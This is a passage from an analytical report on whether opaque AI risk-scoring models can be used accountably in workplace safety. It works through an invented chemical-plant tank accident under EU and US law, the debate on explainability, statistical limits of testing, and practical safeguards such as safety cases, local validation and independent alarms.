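The plant's model probably falls outside the employment category because it scores jobs and does not evaluate workers or choose among them.

A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component. Under the European Union's Omnibus, that term now covers a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people. The tank model may well meet this definition, but a safety component counts as high-risk only in certain settings. These are chiefly regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, and critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that scores permits at a chemical plant appears to be in neither group.

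An employer would therefore be entitled to detailed instructions for software that assigns shifts based on workers' past behaviour but, oddly, not for software that estimates whether a tank is safe to enter. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* notes that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The final version could clarify borderline cases, but it cannot add a category that the Act lacks.

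If a company doctor uses a general chatbot to judge fitness for work, the organisation could take on the supplier's duties under the Act. Those duties apply to an organisation that uses a general system for a high-risk purpose, such as allocating tasks by personal characteristics. Deciding that a worker must not work above two metres because of a health condition looks like such a use. The duties include writing the technical documentation, which the organisation has little means of doing.

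The Omnibus strengthened the help that a company can expect from the original maker when it turns an AI system into a high-risk one. The maker must provide the necessary documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, and makers of general chatbots have a strong incentive to include that restriction in their terms.

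### Training summaries and machine logs

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets, the kinds of licensed, user and artificial data, and the most heavily used websites (for larger companies, the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected). A safety manager could check whether a regulator's website is on that list. The summary would not show which documents the model learned from, whether they were current, or how well it learned them.

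Firms that build products on a general-purpose model are entitled to further documentation from its maker, including a description of the model's capabilities and limits, but an employer who buys the finished product is not. The supplier of the tank model does not have to publish a summary, because a model that only scores permits is not general-purpose.

AI that controls equipment, such as a camera system that stops a robot when someone comes too close, falls under different rules. The Machinery Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and includes two record-keeping requirements:

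- **Software versions:** machines must be able to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload.
- **Safety decisions:** machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must be able to record data on the decisions of their safety software and retain them for one year.

Together, these records would give an investigator much of what they need to reconstruct an accident. But the regulation requires them only so that a national authority can check, after making a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. An injured worker has no right to them under this rule and would need a court order. It is unclear how far the one-year rule covers a model that stopped learning before the sale.

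Until this year, AI safety components in machinery were also due to come under the AI Act's full high-risk rules. The Omnibus removed them from those rules to avoid overlap, and the Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, which is fair if the Commission meets that deadline. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime, although the regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet.

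### What counts as a meaningful explanation

In the leading European case on explaining automated decisions, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The GDPR lets people subject to automated decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the agency argued that its methods were trade secrets.

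The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 (case C-203/22) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach its result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

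That suggestion is a counterfactual explanation. A company can produce one for almost any model, so complexity is a poor reason to refuse. A table of SHAP values would be a worse way to comply because it would not reliably show what change would lead to a different decision.

The Court held that a company can't withhold information simply by declaring its method a trade secret, though the customer has no automatic right to see everything. A company that claims the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't replace that decision with a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

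The ruling would help a worker whom software had ranked or dismissed, but not the worker in the tank, because the GDPR covers personal data and the gas reading and crew size were facts about the job. The right also concerns decisions that software makes alone. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can be such a decision if the organisation that receives it draws strongly on it, so a human signature at the end does not always defeat the claim. A successful claimant gets an account of their own case but no information about how often the system is wrong. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

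The AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. If a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk AI system played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human made the final decision. It does not cover AI in critical infrastructure or regulated products.

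The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it. But probably no one can use it yet, because the provisions that define high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Operators of systems already on sale by then stay exempt until the design changes significantly.

### The tank accident under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs on the supplier's computers. It covers products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If the plant bought its model earlier, the 1985 directive still applies. That directive has no rule on disclosing evidence and does not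 make clear whether software counts as a product.

Suppose that the supplier put the model on the market in 2027 and the worker sues it in an EU country:

1. **He makes a plausible case.** He can produce his medical records, the permit with its score of 12 and a laboratory analysis of the sludge. But he first has to find out that a model was involved.
2. **The court orders disclosure.** The supplier has to hand over relevant evidence that it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. This could include the list of inputs, the test results and the number of tanks with sludge in the training data. The judge can restrict who sees trade secrets and can require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form.
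3. **If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.** It does the same if the worker shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction injured him.
4. **If the evidence still can't explain the 12, he may get help with proof.** The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and he shows that they are likely.
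5. **The supplier can rebut any presumption** with evidence of its own.

The fourth step deals directly with black-box AI. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity and says a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make the case harder to prove. This is sensible because even the supplier's engineers may be unable to explain those characteristics.

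He still has to show that a defect is likely. The invented model card would give him a good start, since it discloses that residue was not an input. The plant's procedure would help him show causation, because the supervisor could not have approved the job if a sound model had scored it at 30 or more.

The same card could also defeat his case, because it included advice against approving entry without an inspection. The supplier would argue that the model did what the card described and that the plant misused it. But courts judge a product by its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its instructions, and a supplier could easily foresee that a busy plant would treat a low score as permission to enter. The outcome would probably depend on how prominently the supplier displayed the warning.

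If the supplier wins on that point, the worker cannot use the directive against his employer, who only used the product. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order users of high-risk AI to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Each country's law governs claims against the employer and access to its emails about the limit of 30.

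The presumptions also let a court decide who pays without anyone having to explain the score. A supplier that expects to lose can settle before it discloses anything, and a confidentiality order may cover any evidence it does disclose. Other plants that use the model might then never learn about the missing residue input.

### General duties in the United States

The United States has no federal safety standard for AI at work. Its main workplace safety law, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce this duty, inspectors must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it could cause serious harm and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Recognition would be hard to show for a new kind of software error,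 because few people in an industry may know that a certain model misjudges sludge, especially if the supplier has told nobody.

For the tank, an inspector could rely on the federal standard on confined spaces instead of the general duty. The standard requires employers to identify and evaluate the hazards before anyone enters, test the air, record the precautions on a permit, and let workers or their representatives observe the testing. A low risk score does not exempt an employer from these requirements, so the inspector could cite the employer for failing to evaluate the sludge and would not need to examine the model.

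A strength of the American approach is that an employer's duty to check the tank applies even when the model is opaque, but this does little for disclosure. The employer must keep cancelled permits for a year, but the standard does not require the permit to mention a model or its score. Inspectors can compel witnesses and documents, but they may have nothing to obtain if the plant neither recorded why it chose 30 nor asked for the supplier's test results.

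Under US law, the company that sold the plant its cleaning solvent must provide a safety data sheet describing the hazards, and workers have a right to read it. If the solvent's ingredients are a trade secret, the manufacturer must still reveal them to a doctor or nurse who needs them for emergency treatment. Federal safety law doesn't require the supplier of the plant's risk model to provide any comparable document. The closest equivalent in another field is the duty to supply model cards with health software, which the HTI-5 rule is about to remove.

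Some states require more disclosure about particular practices. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of their quotas, whether or not an algorithm sets them. A quota is much easier to disclose than the reasons for a risk score.

An injured American worker usually cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces that claim. He can sue the supplier and use pre-trial discovery, which can obtain internal emails, test results and training records. This may produce more disclosure than a European court would order. But if nobody can explain the 12 even after discovery, he would have to persuade a court through expert evidence that the model was defective, because he has no equivalent of the EU's presumption for technically complex products.

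## Can a system be used accountably if nobody can explain its outputs?

If nobody can explain a system's output, a court can't obtain an explanation, though it can still order the supplier to hand over its test results. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee concluded that it was unacceptable to use an AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee said this might mean waiting to use neural networks.

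In safety work, the argument would run as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a safety decision must be able to give reasons for it.
2. An opaque model supplies no reasons for its output that anyone can rely on.
3. Someone who decides on the strength of that output therefore has no reliable reasons to give.
4. So the output should not decide matters of safety.

The demand for reasons follows from what accountability means, and the evidence on SHAP values and chains of thought mostly supports the claim about opaque models. The argument's third step is weak. A supervisor usually can't explain the chemistry of a portable gas detector, but he trusts it because somebody exposed it to a known concentration of gas that morning and it gave the right reading. An inspector can check the record of that test. A person can therefore have a good reason to rely on an output without being able to explain it. The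 argument rules out accountable use of an opaque model only if nobody can test the model well enough to provide such a reason.

### Treatments that nobody could explain

In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a standard drug for mood disorders, is still uncertain. London thinks the demand for explanations suits structural engineering, where engineers understand the causes well enough to say why a bridge will stand. Doctors often lack that understanding, and plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false.

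London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If an opaque model is more accurate than a simple one, using the simple one leads to more missed diagnoses and more needless tests for patients.

The argument comes with strict conditions. London wants regulators to limit each model to the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for specific diseases. The tests should use data from several places, show where the model's accuracy drops, and compare the model with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes. The plant's use of its model to approve entry would not meet these conditions.

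London applies the same reasoning to a well-known neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, so more of them survived. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about the risk under standard care, and that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care. That is true, but somebody has to notice that the predicted risk depends on the care patients already receive, and a readable model makes this much easier.

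The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. An aspirin tablet has the same contents as the tablets in the trial, whereas a supplier can retrain a model after testing it. A model can also be used in conditions that its tests didn't cover, as happened when the Epic Sepsis Model was moved between hospitals.

Plants that share a model are also more likely to all make the same mistake than plants that rely on their own supervisors. Suppose 100 plants each open a similar tank of sludge, and each supervisor has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it. About five supervisors will be wrong, and a second supervisor at each plant would catch most of those mistakes. If all 100 plants instead use one model that has a 5% chance of misjudging all the tanks, the average number of mistakes is still five. But the actual number will be either zero or 100, and running the model again won't catch any of them.

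Drugs can fail in this way too, as thalidomide did, so regulators keep monitoring them after approval. A shared fault also has an advantage, because one correction can protect every plant if the supplier hears about the first accident and tells the other plants. These differences don't refute London's argument, but they mean a model needs more testing than a drug with the same record, and needs it again after each update.

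### Is human judgment any clearer?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, a 2019 article by John Zerilli and colleagues, objects that people are opaque too. Unconscious bias and first impressions influence their decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards may be rationalisations. A judge may settle on a fair outcome first and then search for a precedent to support it. Nobody demands an account of the judge's brain activity, so Zerilli and colleagues consider it a double standard to demand the inner workings of a model. They support a right to the kind of explanation people give each other, which picks out the few considerations that mattered.

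Some psychological research supports them. Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the objection as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because we can ask both to be more transparent. Safety departments already ask this of people when they make supervisors fill in permits rather than depend on their unrecorded judgment. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and defends a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency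 from algorithms than from people.

The best reason for treating people differently from models is that others can check what people say and punish them for lying. If a supervisor says he took a sample of the sludge, an inspector can ask to see it. The supervisor can lose his job if he lied, and knowing this gives him a reason to take the sample, but the prospect of punishment doesn't affect a model.

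Accountability affects the people who sell and use the model, so an employer can use an opaque system accountably if evidence about its performance justifies relying on it.

### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that employers and hospitals seldom need to use black-box models. A post hoc explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin proposes using a model that people can read directly.

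One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 entries, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A model with three rules about age and past crimes was equally accurate. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission, just as the tank supervisor could have seen that residue was not in the formula.

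Rudin also mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes a case from California's 2018 wildfires, when Google replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model.

A leading readable model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its prediction as a sum of separate contributions from each input. In its simplest form, for a model that predicts a probability, this is

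p = σ(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …)

This formula replaces each weight in the three-weight formula from the start of this report with a curve f, so the risk can stay flat up to a certain gas reading and then jump. A safety manager can print the curves and object if one shows risk falling at very high gas readings.

Whether a readable model is less accurate depends on which models it is compared with. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven models of this general type with seven common alternatives on 20 tables of data. After 68,500 runs, they found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.919 for the EBM on 40 datasets, against 0.917 for both LightGBM and XGBoost, popular methods that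 combine many decision trees. The EBM's small lead came from 16 artificial datasets. The averages imply that on the other 24, the three methods were within about 0.001 of each other.

Newer black boxes have pulled ahead. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 leaderboard of 99 entries, tested on 51 datasets. Neural networks that developers had trained in advance on many other tables took the top places, and the best EBM entry came 58th. The leaderboard uses a measure that *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as how far the best method's error on a dataset falls below a given method's error:

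improvability = (error − best error) / error

On average, the lowest error on each dataset was 20.6% below the EBM's and 17.8% below XGBoost's. *TabArena* (2025), which reported the benchmark's original results, put the EBM's gap at 14.4%. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.84, cutting its 0.16 shortfall from a perfect score by 20.6% would raise the AUC to about 0.87. A buyer would gain slightly less than this, because nobody knows beforehand which method will do best on a given dataset, and even the top-ranked method trailed the best one by 4.4% on average.

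Interpretable models probably lose more accuracy on other kinds of data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when an outcome depends on combinations of many inputs, and that decision trees perform worse than neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) claims that researchers have made image models much more readable without losing accuracy. Nobody has done this for a leading language model, so Rudin's advice applies much better to permit scores than to AI-drafted hazard assessments.

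Using a readable model is good advice for permit scores. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. At the plant, noticing that residue was missing from the data and adding it would probably have helped more than a better algorithm. An employer should ask the supplier how a readable model performs on the same test records, and choose it if the difference is small. A readable model can still learn from badly reported injuries, so it needs testing too.

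### What testing can prove

Suppose a model has a true failure rate p and each test case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A record of n cases without a failure therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

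| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures | Time at a plant with 1,000 permits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300 years |

A single failure raises the number of cases needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. By the same rule, perfect agreement about 134 workers in the Italian fitness-for-work study is consistent with a disagreement rate as high as about 2%.

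Even 3,000 cases without an error may not be enough, because the model could still be wrongly approving one job in 1,000. At that rate, a plant that issues 1,000 permits a year would send a crew into a dangerous space about once a year.

The test cases also have to resemble future jobs. If only three of the 3,000 involved sludge, the clean record would be almost worthless as evidence about tanks with sludge. Even if the supplier had tested the model on 40 such tanks without a failure, the upper bound for them would be about 7%.

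Injury records also miss wrong approvals that hurt nobody. If one wrongly approved tank in ten hurts someone, 3,000 approvals without an injury put the injury rate below 1 in 1,000, but the rate of wrong approvals only below 1 in 100. An update also weakens the evidence, because the record comes from the old version. The supplier can run old permits through the new version in minutes, but this is a fair test only if the new version wasn't trained on those permits.

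Nobody can run enough tests to show that the rarest disasters are rare enough. Aviation authorities expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Proving that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore also analyse the design to learn how parts can fail and what happens next. With an opaque model, much of the evidence from design analysis is missing. This is the strongest argument for the House of Lords committee's position, and it applies to models whose mistakes could cause a disaster that no other safeguard would prevent.

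### NIOSH's five options

*Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) summarises five options for managing AI risks that Howard, the director of NIOSH, first set out with Paul Schulte in 2024. The table applies them to the invented plant.

| Option | What it could add at the plant | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Teach safety staff to assess AI | Someone who can question the supplier's test results | The skills are hard to acquire, and experts can't read a complex model either |
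| Evaluate the system jointly with its developer | Test cases about sludge, written by people who know the tanks | It covers only dangers that somebody thinks of, and the supplier may refuse |
| Commission an independent audit | An outsider's view of the data and tests | Methods are immature, and trade secrets may limit access |
| Buy a certified system | Assurance for a buyer with no expertise | It depends on customer demand or a government mandate |
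| Build a safety case | A written argument for this use at this plant | There is little guidance on how to do it |

The CDC suggests auditing AI against existing risk-management standards until better methods exist. It also acknowledges that a design fault can stay hidden until a system is in use, and that people may then struggle to trace the problem to the algorithm. An audit or certificate applies only to the version the auditor examined. A buyer should ask which uses the audit or certificate covers, since a certificate for ranking permits would not support approving them.

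A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tank model, the central claim might be that a score under 30 is a safe basis for entry. The author would have to split this into smaller claims, including one that the model works on tanks with sludge, and give evidence for each. The supplier's 40 records could not support the claim about sludge. Writing the case would have revealed the missing evidence before anyone entered the tank, and the manager who signed it would have had to answer for a specific statement.

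People can write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. People could make the same assumption about a model with a clean record. Someone with no stake in the purchase of the model should therefore try to refute its safety case before a plant accepts it.

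### Checking the model on site

Local validation means testing a model on the employer's own jobs. The plant could run its model for several months while supervisors kept making decisions without seeing the scores. It could then choose 300 low-scored jobs at random and have an experienced person inspect each one for hidden dangers. If that person found none, probably fewer than 1% of the model's low scores would be wrong. The plant would learn this without waiting for an injury or relying on its incident log.

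Repeating a smaller version of the check every month would show whether the model was getting worse, and managers should decide beforehand how many bad scores would make them suspend the model. A rate of 1% would still allow up to ten wrong low scores in 1,000 jobs, so these checks can justify using the model to set priorities but not to replace an inspection.

Software can also withhold scores for jobs that look unlike its training data. John Sadowski gives the example of a ventilation system trained in dry California that malfunctions in humid Florida. A humidity sensor could reveal that mismatch. But the tank model has no input for residue, so such a check could miss a tank full of sludge.

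In the NIOSH-funded article *You vs. the Robot Factory*, Sadowski (2025) also points out that safety staff can measure many hazards without understanding the algorithm. For example, they can compare the air in a building under an AI-controlled ventilation system with the air under an ordinary one. Such measurements are a practical response to opacity when staff can take them before the hazard hurts anyone.

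### Limits and independent safeguards

An employer can also limit how the system's output affects inspections. If a high score adds an inspection but a low score never removes one, a wrong low score leaves the crew with the protection it already had. The employer can justify that rule without explaining any score. Supervisors may still inspect less carefully after seeing a low score, so the software should hide low scores from them. The rule also saves no inspection time, so a manager under pressure to cut costs may eventually want to relax it.

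Sometimes the best way to limit AI is not to use it. Anyone can understand and test a door switch that shuts off machinery when someone enters a restricted area, and Sadowski asks whether a camera system that does the same job would be any safer than that switch or a laser curtain.

When AI does a job that a switch can't, the employer can still add the switch as a separate safeguard. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) favours this approach for warehouse robots, with safety systems independent of the AI that steers them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in November 2025, also allows for extra measures, such as supervising what the AI does, when nobody can understand a model's workings well enough.

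Independence also makes testing easier. If a model and a separate alarm each miss one danger in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same danger about once in 10,000 cases. Ruling out a higher rate by testing them together would take 30,000 cases in which at least one catches the danger. Testing each separately would give roughly the same assurance after a few hundred cases without a miss.

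The calculation is wrong if one fault can make both the model and the safeguard fail. At the plant, the model used a gas reading from before the work began, and a safeguard that relied on the same reading would also have missed the gas in the sludge. A detector on the worker's clothing would keep measuring as he disturbed the sludge. Some gases overcome people too quickly for an alarm to help, so the crew would also need a fan running throughout the job, with an interlock that keeps the hatch shut until the fan is on.

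### Authority to refuse

Somebody also has to be able to stop a job that the model has scored as safe. Wood and Rebera argue that people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have good practical judgment and know enough about what it does. They write mainly about soldiers, who train for situations that no rulebook covers, but a supervisor who notices an odd smell near a tank is using the same ability. They also treat judgment as a finite resource, so a supervisor who has to examine 40 permits in a shift will have little left for the last few.

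The proposal is better suited to catching unusual dangers than to proving that someone would catch them. An inspector can't easily audit good judgment that nobody can reduce to rules, and a confident supervisor may be wrong. The plant should therefore combine the proposal with records and tests.

The employer should name one person for each shift who can refuse any job without proving the score wrong, and give that person time to look at the tank. It should record each refusal and what the inspection then found. If the named person has approved 1,000 low-scored jobs and refused none, managers should ask whether all of them were safe or whether refusing would have got that person into trouble.
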